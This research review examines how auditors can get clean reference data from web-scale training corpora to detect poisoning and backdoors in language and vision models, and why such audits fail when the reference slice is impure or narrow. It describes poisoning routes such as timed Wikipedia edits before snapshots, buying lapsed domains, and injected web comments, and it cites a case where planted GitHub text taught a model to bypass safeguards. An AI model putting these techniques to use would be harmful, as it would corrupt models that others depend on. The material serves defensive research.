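# Obtaining clean reference data from web-scale training corpora, and the limits of audits that rely on it

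## What a clean reference slice is and why an audit needs one

Data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering training data to change how a machine learning model behaves after training. One family of defences compares the training data with a small set that the auditor believes to be clean, called the *reference slice*. The auditor measures how far each remaining item departs from the slice and flags the items that depart most. Researchers also call the slice a base set, a trusted set or an auxiliary dataset. A firm that photographs its own products can make one in an afternoon, but it is harder for a developer who trains on text scraped from the open web, because almost all of that text comes from strangers.

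### How a web corpus comes about

A *corpus* is all the data a model trains on. In this report, that is mostly text, or images with captions, that automated programs called crawlers have fetched from the web. Many developers start from the files of Common Crawl, a public web archive that releases a new crawl most months. Common Crawl reports that its August 2026 crawl holds 2.14 billion pages, or 360 tebibytes of uncompressed content.

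*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open language models, gives the later steps with counts. Its developers took 104 crawls, running to the end of 2024, and stripped the page code from the text. Rule-based filters then cut 252.6 billion documents to 38.8 billion by dropping pages from blocklisted addresses, pages that were very short or very long, pages full of symbols, internal repetition or stock spam phrases, and pages without English text. Deduplication removed exact copies, then near copies, then long passages that recurred word for word, leaving 9.7 billion documents. Small classifiers sorted these by topic and estimated quality. The developers then drew a training mix of about six trillion tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes). About three quarters of the mix was web pages, and the rest was mainly academic papers, code and mathematics.

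Other pipelines are similar; *FLUX* (2026) describes their core design as largely homogeneous. In *CuraWeb* (2026), removing exact copies alone cut 184.9 billion raw documents to 41.4 billion. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes a model trained on 20.7 trillion tokens.

Programs score every document in a web-scale training corpus, and people see samples at best. One person spending ten seconds on each of the 9.7 billion documents in the Olmo 3 pool, without sleeping, would need about 3,000 years. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) write in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that such datasets are too large for humans to scrutinize. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) write in *AI Integrity* that sampling and manual inspection become less likely to find a small amount of poison as datasets grow.

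The programs also mostly score form. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tracks the output of tools that opponents of AI run against crawlers. One of these tools serves code with deliberate errors. Fabricated facts, misused programming interfaces or broken logic appeared in 66.5% of its code samples, yet 93.6% of its code passed a public filtering pipeline, compared with 95.0% of ordinary source code. The paper also reports 564 distinct documents from such tools in Common Crawl and one page in FineWeb, a published training dataset. A single page does not amount to an attack, and the tool that generated it is designed to waste crawlers' time. The pass rates matter more because they show that a quality filter can remove very little incorrect content.

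### Poison, backdoors and the meaning of "clean"

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines poisoning attacks broadly as adversarial attacks during the training stage. A *poisoned example* is a training item that someone has placed or altered to change what the trained model does. The *contamination rate* of a dataset is the share of its items that are poisoned. Some poisoning makes a model worse at everything. Developers can usually detect this kind from the model's ordinary performance scores, as NIST notes, but by then they have paid for the training.

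A *backdoor* is harder to notice because it is behaviour learned from poisoned examples that appears only when the input contains a particular signal, the *trigger*. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained a language model with a harmless backdoor that makes it switch from English to German when the trigger appears in its prompt. They measured three quantities. The *attack success rate* is how often the trained model does what the poisoner wanted on the targeted inputs, here the share of outputs that switched to German after the trigger. Clean accuracy is the share of outputs that stayed in English when there was no trigger. Near-trigger accuracy is the share that stayed in English when the prompt contained a similar but different string. A tester who does not know the trigger is very unlikely to notice a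 backdoor that scores high on all three, because every prompt the tester is likely to try gets a normal answer.

That is why it makes sense to examine the data as well as the finished model. The same team found that about 250 documents can be enough for a simple backdoor, so a corpus of billions could be almost entirely sound and still contain enough poisoned documents to create one.

Corpus builders rarely use "clean" to mean free of poison, so a corpus could pass their tests and still contain a backdoor. In *Olmo 3*, a "clean base dataset" is one without repeated text. *FLUX* divides undesirable web data into noise and semantically weak content, but a fluent, informative document written to poison a model is neither. The pipeline in *JoyAI-LLM Flash* comes a little closer because it blocks known malicious domains and uses a classifier for sensitive content, but a poisoned page can be on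 a reputable site and contain nothing sensitive.

Here, clean means free of deliberate poisoning. Some researchers also use the word for text that no AI model wrote, and that sense is noted where it matters. Text can be clean in one sense but not the other. A person can write poison by hand, and the corpus described in *JoyAI-LLM Flash* includes large amounts of synthetic text that its developers added on purpose.

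### The general form of the audit

A *trusted-data audit* compares each item *x* of an untrusted corpus with a reference slice *R* and flags the items that differ. The auditor chooses a score *s*(*x*, *R*) that grows as *x* looks less like the contents of *R*, and a threshold *τ*. Items that score below *τ* stay in the corpus. The auditor removes each item that scores above *τ* or sends it to a person or a slower test for inspection.

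A simple version for text turns every document into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar documents get similar lists. The score is the distance from *x* to the nearest document in *R*.

Two rates describe how well the procedure works. The *detection rate* is the share of poisoned examples that the audit flags, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of clean examples that it flags. Lowering *τ* can raise either rate but never lowers one. In a corpus of 9.7 billion documents, even a 1% false-alarm rate would flag about 97 million clean documents for removal or inspection.

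An auditor needs *R* because looking for oddities in the corpus alone means judging the data against a standard that includes the poison. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) describes how defences that use no trusted data generally work. The defender computes parameters *β* from the whole dataset *D*, clean and poisoned together, gives each point an anomaly score that depends on *β*, discards the highest scorers (for example, the top 5% of each class), and trains on the rest. One such defence discards points that lie far from their five nearest neighbours, but a tight cluster of poisoned points gets through because the points are close neighbours of one another.

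Koh and colleagues tested five defences of this kind on linear classifiers, which are far simpler than language models. With the defences in place, adding poisoned data equal to 3% of the clean data raised a spam filter's error from 3% to 24% and a film-review classifier's error from 12% to 29%.

A trusted-data audit computes *β* from *R* instead of from *D*. The nearest-neighbour defence then measures distances to trusted points only, so the poisoned points in the cluster can no longer make one another look normal. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt et al., 2017) distinguishes an outlier detector trained independently, which poisoned data cannot affect, from one that the poison can also attack. The independence has to be complete, because if the auditor's embedding model was trained on the same corpus, the poisoner can still influence the scores through that model.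 Even a fully independent standard does nothing against a poisoned example that closely resembles the contents of *R*.

The comparison is meaningful only if *R* has high *purity* and good *coverage*. Purity is the share of the slice that is clean. A poisoned item in *R* does more damage than one elsewhere because it makes similar items look normal, and several published defences fail when less than 1% of the slice is poisoned. Coverage is how well *R* represents the kinds of data in the rest of the corpus. If *R* contains only encyclopedia articles, the audit will score recipes, forum arguments and repair manuals as unusual, and the auditor must either discard much of the clean data or raise *τ* until the audit catches very little. High purity and good coverage are hard to get together because tightly controlled sources tend to be narrow, while broad ones tend to let anyone contribute.

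An auditor cannot directly observe a slice's purity or coverage, so the audit also needs a reason to believe the slice has both. The possible grounds are provenance, inspection and statistical inference.

*Provenance* is the record of where an item came from, when someone collected it and what has happened to it since. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance that the US National Security Agency issued with partner agencies in the United States, Australia, New Zealand and Britain, recommends keeping provenance in signed, append-only records. It also recommends cryptographic hashes, which are short codes computed from a file that will no longer match if anyone alters it. A matching hash proves that a file hasn't changed since someone computed the hash, but not that the file was clean at that point.

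In inspection, people or tools they trust examine the items themselves. This can catch poison that came through a reputable source, provided the inspector can see it. Statistical inference uses only patterns within the corpus to try to separate clean items from poisoned ones. Its main use here is *sifting*, which means selecting a presumably clean subset from a possibly contaminated dataset without outside clean data. Sifting brings back the problem that *R* was supposed to remove, because any poison is again among the data that set the standard. It can succeed only if the auditor starts with a true and justified assumption about the clean data or the poison.

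### How the clean slice became a standard assumption

NIST dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against a system that generated signatures for computer worms. Defences followed within two years, and not all of them needed trusted data. In 2008 Cretu and colleagues introduced the term "data sanitization" to machine learning. Their defence used each training point's arrival time, because they expected an attack to show up only in short stretches of a long record. In the same year Nelson and colleagues proposed Reject on Negative Impact, which did start from a trusted subset. It trained one model on the trusted data alone and another on the trusted data plus a single new point, and rejected the point if the two models differed significantly. Ten years later Paudice and colleagues published the nearest-neighbour detector that measures distances to trusted points only.

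By 2022, a clean set had become a common resource for defenders. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of the field, lists a separate, clean validation set among the four things a defender may have, along with the training data, the training procedure and the model's parameters. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) lists the clean-set sizes that different defences assume: two assume 100 examples, three assume 1,000, and another assumes a fifth of the training data, which is 10,000 images for CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark of small labelled photographs. Han and colleagues consider even hundreds of examples often impractical, because each one must be checked carefully and the work grows in proportion to the number.

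Papers usually justify assuming a clean set only briefly. *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (2024) assumes 250 guaranteed clean examples and says that trusted human labour could generate them or select them from the dataset. This sounds reasonable for 250 photographs of familiar objects, at least if people can recognise poisoned examples by sight. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *META-SIFT*, objected that the literature had assumed a clean set with little discussion of whether the assumption holds, while it was becoming common to train on entirely untrusted sources such as the internet. The NSA guidance likewise says of web-scale datasets that "one cannot simply assume that these datasets are clean".

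Koh, Steinhardt and Liang describe three difficulties with relying on a trusted dataset. It might be expensive or even impossible to collect. A defender who could collect a large one could train on it alone and have no poisoning problem left to solve. And defences that rely on trusted data are especially vulnerable to an attacker who compromises that data, for instance with poisoned items that look correct to a human expert.

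A spam filter in 2018 could be trained on a few thousand vetted messages alone, but a language model that needs six trillion tokens still has to use untrusted data, however good the reference slice is. Scale also makes coverage much harder. Ten thousand images are a fifth of the CIFAR-10 training set, while ten thousand documents are about one in a million of the Olmo 3 web pool and would have to represent all the rest. Koh and colleagues left open whether a small amount of trusted data can be used to defeat attackers without also rejecting clean data that doesn't resemble it.

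For web data, the first question is whether someone who trains on scraped text or images can obtain a reference slice that is pure and broad enough, and have good grounds for believing that it is. If they cannot, the next question is what an audit can still show.

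## How pure and how representative the slice must be

Before looking for a clean slice, an auditor has to decide how good it must be. Size is the easiest requirement to meet, since Zeng and colleagues report that a slice smaller than 1% of the dataset can support an effective defence. Purity and coverage are harder, and several experiments have measured what happens when a slice falls short on either. Most of these experiments test defences that repair or inspect a finished model, and only a few test defences that score individual items, as a trusted-data audit does. The results are still useful here because all of these defences rely on a clean slice.

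### What a few poisoned items do

Before proposing their own method for selecting clean data, Zeng and colleagues put a few poisoned or mislabelled images into the slice used by each of five well-known defences.

| Defence | Bad items in the slice | Measure | Clean slice | Contaminated slice | Without the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency-based detector | 1 in 100 | Poisoned images caught | 99.95% | 3.11% | 50% (guessing) |
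| MNTD | 10 in 1,000 | AUC | 99.92 | 62.78 | 50 (guessing) |
| Neural Cleanse | 30 in 1,000 | Attack success rate | 18.83% | 62.67% | 97.4% |
| I-BAU | 8 in 1,000 | Attack success rate | 12.58% | 81.82% | 97.4% |
| MW-Net | 20 in 100 (mislabelled) | Model accuracy | 91.18% | 81.84% | 69.99% |

AUC, given here as a percentage, is the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen bad case as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one.

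The frequency-based detector is the closest of the five to a trusted-data audit. It separates images into coarse and fine patterns, because many triggers leave unusual traces in the fine ones. The defender trains it on clean images from the slice and on copies with invented triggers added. If one of the supposedly clean images contains the real trigger, the detector can learn to treat that trigger as a sign of clean data. That would explain why it did far worse than guessing.

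MNTD tests whole models for backdoors. The defender trains many small models, some on the unmodified slice and some on copies with invented triggers added, and then trains a classifier to tell the two groups apart. If the slice is poisoned, the models meant to be clean examples can contain backdoors too.

Neural Cleanse and I-BAU repair a backdoored model by finding a pattern that makes it misclassify images from the slice, then training it to classify images correctly even when the pattern is present. This weakens the link between the trigger and the poisoner's chosen label. A poisoned image in the slice has the real trigger and the wrong label, so training on it strengthens that link. Zeng and colleagues think I-BAU is more sensitive to poisoned images than Neural Cleanse because it adds the pattern to fewer images, so the poison can outweigh them more easily.

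MW-Net deals with wrong labels by giving each training example a weight and adjusting the weights until the model does well on the slice. If some of the slice's own labels are wrong, doing well on the slice partly means learning those errors.

These results don't give a single purity threshold. I-BAU failed with 0.8% of its slice poisoned, while MW-Net still added about 12 points of accuracy when 20% of the labels were wrong in both its slice and the training data. The table gives only one level of contamination for each defence, so it doesn't show where the damage starts.

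### Larger models and smaller doses

Later work on CLIP, a family of models that match images with captions, found damage at much lower levels. *CleanCLIP* (2023) introduced a way to repair a backdoored model by training it further on clean image-caption pairs. One objective rewards the model for matching each image to its caption, which preserves its ordinary ability. A second rewards it for representing altered copies of the same image, or of the same caption, in similar ways, which weakens the backdoor. The repair greatly reduced the attack's success rate, which had been about 99.9%, without lowering accuracy on clean images.

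Verma, Bhatt and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Backdoor Mitigation in Vision-Language Models Depends on the Pre-Training Objective*, found that this success depends on how the developer originally trained the model, so even a perfectly pure slice doesn't guarantee a repair. They trained models on six million pairs, 3,000 of them poisoned, and repaired them with 100,000 clean pairs. They counted a repair as successful if it brought attack success down to 5% or less without a significant loss of accuracy. The repair succeeded on a model trained only to match images with captions, whose accuracy was 23.76% before and 24.04% after. When the original training had also included the second objective, getting attack success that low cut accuracy from 23.86% to 13.05%. Neither doubling the clean data nor making five times as many passes through it solved the problem.

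Verma and colleagues then put five poisoned pairs among the 100,000, which still left the slice ten times cleaner than the training data. The simpler model kept its accuracy, but the attack now worked 30–50% of the time. The model with both objectives had to lose about 80% of its accuracy before attack success fell to 5%. Its best version tended to appear partway through the repair, and further training could make it both less accurate and easier to attack. A defender who does not know the trigger cannot measure attack success, and so has trouble telling when to stop.

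*GARD* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) measured how a repair's effectiveness changes as poisoned images are added to the slice. The repair alters each image in the slice to move the model's internal representation of it as far as possible, then trains the model to represent the altered image like the original. The slice contained 20,000 photographs, 20 from each of 1,000 classes, and the repair was tested against a backdoor called BadCLIP. With a clean slice, attack success after the repair was 0.82%. One poisoned image raised it to 19.03%, two to 68.68% and twenty to 98.80%. Accuracy on clean images stayed between 60% and 61.1% throughout, so a defender who checked only accuracy would not have noticed the difference.

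Wang and colleagues gave every poisoned image the label that the attack targeted, so a single poisoned image among 20,000 was 0.005% of the slice but almost 5% of the 21 images in its class. The purity of the whole slice can therefore be misleading. Purity among the items that resemble the poisoner's target matters more, but the auditor doesn't know which items those are.

Some methods are much less fragile. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) describes a detector that compares a model's inputs with a trusted set while the model is in use. The detector makes many small changes to the model's parameters and records how the error on each input changes. If the model handles an input in the normal way, the error on that input should rise and fall with the errors on the trusted examples. The input's score is the average correlation between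 its error and theirs.

On CIFAR-10, the benchmark of small photographs, this detector's AUC was 0.984 with a clean trusted set, 0.979 when 1% of the set contained the attack's own trigger, and 0.931 at 5%. Images with a different trigger made almost no difference. The drops were probably small because the score averages over the whole set, so a few bad examples change it only slightly. By contrast, a defence that trains on its slice can learn a strong pattern from very few examples. Consistent with this explanation, a variant that averages within each class and keeps the highest result was affected more, and its AUC fell from 0.997 to 0.878 at 5%.

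How pure the slice must be depends partly on which score the auditor uses. A score that uses only the distance to the nearest trusted document is likely to be fragile, because a single poisoned document in the slice can determine it.

### When the slice is clean but unfamiliar

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) kept the slice clean but varied its source in *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification*. They tested seven backdoor-removal methods against seven attacks, using slices equal in size to 5% of the training data. One slice came from the training data itself, after the researchers used perfect knowledge of which items were poisoned to remove them. Another consisted of images set aside before training. The rest were synthetic images from generative models, images with changed brightness and, for CIFAR-10, images from the larger ImageNet collection, shrunk to match.

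Unfamiliar data mainly reduce accuracy. Wei and colleagues report CIFAR-10 results for six of the methods against BadNets, a simple attack that stamps a small patch on images. Ordinary fine-tuning, which continues training on the slice, left accuracy at 88.72% with the reserved images and 76.42% with the external ones. Across the six methods, accuracy was 3.5 to 12.3 points lower with the external images than with the reserved ones. With synthetic images it was at most about 2.5 points lower, and with one method it was higher. Methods that change few of the model's parameters generally lost less accuracy.

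Attack success hardly changed. It stayed below 3.3% for every combination of the six methods and the four kinds of unseen data, and for four of the methods it was slightly lower with external images than with reserved ones. Unfamiliar data sometimes helped. Fine-tuning on familiar training images did poorly at removing the Blended backdoor, whose trigger is a faint picture mixed into the whole image, and unseen images worked better. Wei and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar data pushes the model further from its backdoored state. But the benefit was not reliable, and for attacks that familiar data already handled well, unseen data sometimes made the outcome more variable.

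A repaired model can also have a low attack success rate and still classify poorly. On Tiny ImageNet, a benchmark with 200 classes, one method used synthetic images to repair a BadNets model and reduced attack success to 0.04%, but the model's accuracy was only 15.39%. Wei and colleagues raised the accuracy to 39.62% by adjusting each synthetic image until the suspect model classified it more confidently under its correct label. This adjustment makes outside data more useful for repair, but it would be doubtful in an audit because the suspect model would then influence the standard used to judge its own training data.

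*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) reports a similar test on LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers in text about images. The method briefly trains a fresh copy of the model on clean examples to see how normal training changes its parameters, then removes the changes in the suspect model that don't fit that pattern. Matching clean data brought attack success to zero, and so did clean data from another image collection, with much shorter captions, or from a different task. Caption quality was lower with the mismatched data. The method has to start from an earlier version of the model without the backdoor, which a developer who trains from scratch on an untrusted corpus doesn't have.

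These repairs can work with unfamiliar data because they only need to disturb the backdoor. A trusted-data audit has a harder task because it treats unfamiliarity as evidence of poison. In a separate test, Keenan and colleagues found that a slightly modified version of their detector distinguished ordinary CIFAR-10 images from harmless images of quite different kinds, with an AUC of about 0.90. This is a good result for a tool meant to spot unusual inputs, but an auditor looking for poison would count those harmless images as false alarms.

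Han and colleagues compared training images with expert-verified examples and found that the spread of clean examples across classes mattered more than their number. Size still matters for some methods. They note that the accuracy of a defence called De-Pois falls from roughly 0.9 to 0.7 as its clean slice shrinks from 20% of the training data towards 0.5%.

### The conflict between purity and coverage

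A slice taken from the corpus resembles the rest of it but may contain the poison. Using a controlled outside source makes purity more likely, but the slice tends to be narrower. Wei and colleagues avoided this conflict in their experiments because they either set images aside before adding any poison or knew exactly which ones they had poisoned. This kept their familiar slices clean, but someone who downloads a web corpus cannot do either.

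A larger slice covers more kinds of data but is less likely to be pure. If an auditor draws *n* items at random from a corpus with contamination rate *ε*, the slice will contain *nε* poisoned items on average, and the chance that it contains none is (1 − *ε*)<sup>*n*</sup>, or roughly e<sup>−*nε*</sup>.

How much this matters depends on *ε*. Han and colleagues cite work by Carlini and others showing that an adversary could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, a web-scale image dataset. At that rate, a random slice of 20,000 items would contain two poisoned ones on average and would be pure only about 14% of the time. Two poisoned images were enough to defeat the repair that Wang and colleagues tested. If the Olmo 3 web pool had only 250 poisoned documents among its 9.7 billion, a random slice of 20,000 would almost certainly be pure, and one of ten million would be pure about 77% of the time.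 So a random slice may well be pure when poison is very rare, but the auditor doesn't know *ε*, and coverage would still be thin.

Most of the evidence so far comes from image models, often trained on small benchmarks. Keenan and colleagues tested their detector on backdoored versions of two open language models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, and its AUC was at least 0.98 in every case. They used 313 trusted prompts, and a further 4,096 clean samples to guide the changes to the parameters. Both sets were clean and resembled the ordinary prompts in the test, so the result shows how well the detector can work on a language model when the slice is good. They measured the effect of contamination only on CIFAR-10, an image dataset.

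Another of their experiments shows the effect of a coverage gap in text data. They used a language model that judges sums correctly when the prompt names Alice and by a different, wrong rule when it names Bob. With only Alice's examples in the trusted set, the detector separated Bob's examples perfectly, even though the model answered just "True" or "False" in both cases. The detector singled out Bob's examples because nothing in the trusted set relied on his rule, even though the rule was not the result of poisoning.

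Coverage is also harder to define for text. With CIFAR-10 an auditor can take the same number of images from each of ten classes, but web text has no agreed list of classes. The auditor has to choose how to divide it, perhaps by topic, language and type of site. If the division is too coarse, the sample can miss whole kinds of document. A finer division needs more trusted examples, and a single poisoned document makes up a larger share of each small group.

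## Where a web corpus might supply trusted text

The reasons to trust web text depend on its source. Moderators may have monitored it, an archive may have stored it before anyone had much reason to poison it, or a known person may have written it. Text from any of these sources could still be poisoned, and each source lacks some kinds of text.

### Encyclopedias and other moderated sites

Wikipedia is an obvious first candidate. Volunteers watch its articles and undo most vandalism quickly, and a public history records every edit. These are good reasons to trust an article that many people have read over a long period, but weaker reasons to trust its copy in a training dataset.

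Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) explained in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* how a Wikipedia snapshot can keep a malicious edit that has been removed from the live article. Wikipedia forbids crawlers on the live site, so dataset builders download periodic snapshots of the whole encyclopedia. If someone makes a malicious edit shortly before a snapshot, it stays in the snapshot even if a volunteer undoes it an hour later. At the time, outsiders could predict when each snapshot would copy a given article. Using only records of past edits, the team estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of the English articles in a snapshot. Wikipedia's limits on editing and its blocks on abusive accounts would probably have kept the real figure lower. Estimates for other languages were as high as 25.3%.

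The team proposed two safeguards. Copying articles in random order over 24 hours would protect about 89.5% of them, because volunteers took 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism. Alternatively, Wikipedia could hold each snapshot for a day and apply any corrections that trusted moderators made in the meantime. Of the vandalism they eventually catch, moderators undo about 50% within five minutes and 90% within a day. An auditor can get a similar benefit without Wikipedia's help by choosing versions of articles that went unchallenged for weeks. Neither safeguard works against small changes that look valid to a human reviewer, and a rarely read article can go unchallenged because nobody checked it.

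Wikipedia's coverage is also narrow. Question-and-answer sites such as Stack Exchange add some variety, but their users mostly vote on whether an answer is helpful, not on whether someone planted it.

### Hashes and provenance records

Carlini and colleagues found another weakness in ten web-scale image datasets. The maintainers publish lists of links with captions or labels, and each user downloads the images separately. An image can therefore change after the maintainers index it. If a web address lapses, someone else can also buy it. Between 0.29% and 6.48% of the images in each dataset were at lapsed addresses. An attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of any of the datasets for less than $60 a year.

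Carlini and colleagues looked for signs of such an attack in two of the datasets and found none. By August 2022, 183 million of the 408 million images in LAION-400M had changed since its release the year before. None of the few thousand sites the team sampled appeared malicious, so a changed image is very weak evidence of poisoning.

The proposed safeguard was to publish a cryptographic hash of each item with its link. A user who later downloads the item recomputes the hash and discards the item if the hashes differ.

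An item poisoned before the maintainers hashed it will pass every later check. COYO-700M, one of the ten datasets, took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release 0.1% of its images were on expired domains that anyone could have bought for a total of under $1,000. If the maintainers had computed the hashes that day, instead of when they first saw each image, they might have hashed poisoned replacements.

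Checking hashes also rejects a lot of harmless data. Of the 3.3 million images in the 2018 dataset Conceptual Captions, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Many of the others had probably just changed size or file format. A perceptual hash, which tolerates small changes, would keep more of them, but an attacker can design an image that falsely matches. The maintainers of six of the ten datasets nevertheless adopted cryptographic hashes after the team contacted them.

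Hashing is one part of a provenance record. Banerjee and Aarne recommend keeping a full record for every item and storing the data on media that nobody can overwrite. These measures protect a slice once the auditor has it and help trace the source of any poison found later, but they don't give the auditor a reason to trust the slice in the first place.

It is hard to find a reason to trust text from a general web crawl. Carlini and colleagues point out that Common Crawl has no trusted original to compare with, no curator who could recognise malicious edits, and no realistic limit on how much an honest page may change. They suggest trusting only content that appears on many different sites, so that an attacker would have to poison many of them. This rule would exclude most original writing, which usually appears on only one site.

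### Visitors' comments on trusted sites

An auditor might treat pages from a list of reputable sites as trusted text, though many pages also contain text from visitors. Graf and colleagues measured how much visitor text could reach a training corpus. Their method, HalfLife, estimates the chance that text an outsider adds to a page survives every stage between the web and the finished dataset. They ran the tests on stored copies of pages and posted nothing to real sites.

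They first examined 181,857 pages from a recent Common Crawl release and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. They then replaced the existing comments in their copies with short poisoned texts and ran the software that extracts plain text from a page. The poisoned text survived this step 71.9% of the time. Finally, they applied the filters used for Dolma 3, the dataset behind the Olmo 3 models. Of the pages that reached each filter, 28.8% passed the general rules, 40.4% the English-language test and 47.1% the quality test, so about 5.5% passed all three. The overall estimate is the product of the stages:

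0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or about 0.13% of documents.

By comparison, all of Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. The comparison is rough because the 0.13% is a share of crawled pages, not of a processed dataset like Dolma 3.

The figure of 0.13% of crawled pages is an upper limit. It assumes that an attacker exploits every page with a comment section, and it ignores protections against automated posting that don't appear in a stored copy. It also comes from a single filtering pipeline. But an attacker would need far fewer pages, since a few hundred documents can be enough for a simple backdoor.

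The same method gave a very different result for advertisements, which also put outsiders' text on web pages. The text of the advertisements never reached the dataset, because advertisements usually load through scripts after the page itself, and Common Crawl stores pages without running scripts.

Graf and colleagues also tested whether such text would change a model. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on Dolma 3 web text, adding passages that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They measured how often each model gave a higher probability to a statement favouring the chosen company than to the same statement with the names swapped. Models trained without these passages did so 51% to 57% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points the passages added to this rate, before and after instruction tuning, a later stage of training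 that teaches a model to respond to requests.

| Parameters | Before tuning: 0.001% poison | Before tuning: 0.01% | Before tuning: 0.1% | After tuning: 0.001% poison | After tuning: 0.01% | After tuning: 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 9.5 | 18.6 | 1.8 | 5.5 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 16.0 | 20.1 | 3.1 | 5.3 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 15.1 | 19.6 | 4.2 | 2.9 | 4.9 |
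| 709 million | 11.1 | 17.6 | 20.7 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 18.7 | 19.0 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 2.6 |

Before tuning, the smallest dose had more effect on larger models. Tuning removed much of the effect, especially in the two largest models, where at most 3.3 points remained. This is mildly reassuring, but the test measured a general preference rather than a backdoor. Graf and colleagues cite earlier work in which backdoors survived later training. The doses are also shares of tokens, while the 0.13% estimate is a share of pages. The injected texts averaged only 37.5 words, so their share of tokens would be much smaller than their share of pages.

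When choosing pages for a reference slice, one can apply a site's reputation only to the text its owners wrote. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments before extracting the text, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, and comparing successive copies of a page to find newly added text. Removing comments makes a slice safer but also removes much of the web's informal conversation.

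### The examples behind quality filters

Most developers already use something like a reference slice. To build a quality filter, they choose examples of good text and train a classifier to recognise similar documents. Graf and colleagues describe educational value and resemblance to Wikipedia as typical standards. An auditor could use the same examples as a reference slice, or use the documents that score highest. In the Dolma 3 pipeline, the score a document needs depends on its topic, and an auditor could use the same topic labels to make a slice cover many subjects.

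The text in such a set reads well, but that is weak evidence that nobody planted it. In the HalfLife test, 7.2% of pages passed the filters with their natural comments and 5.5% passed with poisoned ones. Graf and colleagues did not consider the difference significant. The classifier scores whole documents, so a good article can pass with a poisoned comment underneath. A high threshold also favours polished prose, so the set covers a narrower range of text.

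Banerjee and Aarne warn that an attacker could corrupt the examples used to train a filter and so weaken everything that depends on it. They suggest planting known malicious samples to check that the filter still catches them. Such a test can reveal that a filter has stopped working, but it can't show whether the filter would catch an unfamiliar kind of poisoning.

### Older crawls and AI-written text

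The auditor could also take the slice from a crawl made before 2022. Few people then had a reason to plant text for language models, and models had written very little of the web. Text in a crawl can't be newer than the crawl itself, so the auditor doesn't have to trust the date printed on a page. The auditor should use the archived copy, because downloading the same addresses again could return newer content.

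If "clean" means written by people, there is good evidence that old crawls are mostly clean. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) examined 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl releases and treated the 30 releases from before January 2022 as human-written. Models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3 had produced some web text by then, but not much. The team ran a commercial AI detector on 20,100 pages from those 30 releases, and it flagged two as AI-generated.

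Newer crawls contain much more AI text. Visokay and colleagues estimate that about 24% of the pages in the August 2026 crawl contained text that AI had written or edited. The share was 29.5% on .com sites but only about 6% on .gov and .edu sites. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) report signs of AI authorship on 10% of English-language pages in July 2026. Both teams used the same open detector, but Visokay and colleagues added a second one for English pages and corrected for the errors of both. The level is uncertain, but both studies found a steep rise.

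The share is higher among new pages. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) sampled English-language pages from the Internet Archive and classified about 35% of newly published websites as AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025. In a July 2026 sample, Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI authorship on over a third of the pages published after ChatGPT's release.

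These figures make a pre-2022 slice more valuable as a sample of human writing but less suitable as a standard for judging new text. Dolezal and colleagues found that AI-written pages were 33% more similar to one another in meaning than other pages, and scored about twice as high on average for positive sentiment. An audit sensitive to these differences could flag a large part of a recent crawl without finding any poison. It could also flag ordinary human writing about events, products or software that didn't exist in 2021.

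An old slice may also contain poison, because people could edit wikis, post comments and buy lapsed web addresses long before 2022. Older text probably contains less poison aimed at language models, but this expectation rests on a guess about people's motives, not on a measurement.

An auditor who needs recent human writing could start with government and university sites, where the AI share is lowest, but would get mostly institutional prose. Both old and new crawls also probably contain too little from sites that require payment or a login. Pew Research Center's *Methodology*, which describes how Bestvater and colleagues collected their data, notes this likely limitation of Common Crawl.

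### Openly licensed and public-domain collections

Two large collections offer much better records than a general crawl. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes eight terabytes of text, mostly English, from 30 sources. *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) describes about two trillion tokens in many languages, and most of that text has a recorded source address and licence. Either collection is large enough to supply a reference set of any reasonable size.

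Both teams checked whether they had permission to use the text, and both worried about licence laundering, which means redistributing someone else's work under a licence that its owner never granted. To avoid it, Kandpal and colleagues used only sources where they were confident that the licence came from the copyright holder. They checked the 1,000 largest sites in their web portion by hand and chose more than 2,000 YouTube channels individually. They rejected the research catalogue OpenAlex because its licence information was unreliable, whereas Langlais and colleagues built most of their science collection from it.

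A licence check covers who owns a text and how others may use it, but a poisoned document can have a valid licence. Common Pile includes Stack Exchange posts, discussions from the code-hosting site GitHub, chat logs, wikis and public source code, all of which accept contributions from strangers. Banerjee and Aarne describe how a security researcher placed malicious text in public GitHub repositories in 2025, and how the model DeepSeek R1 learned from it a way for users to bypass its safeguards.

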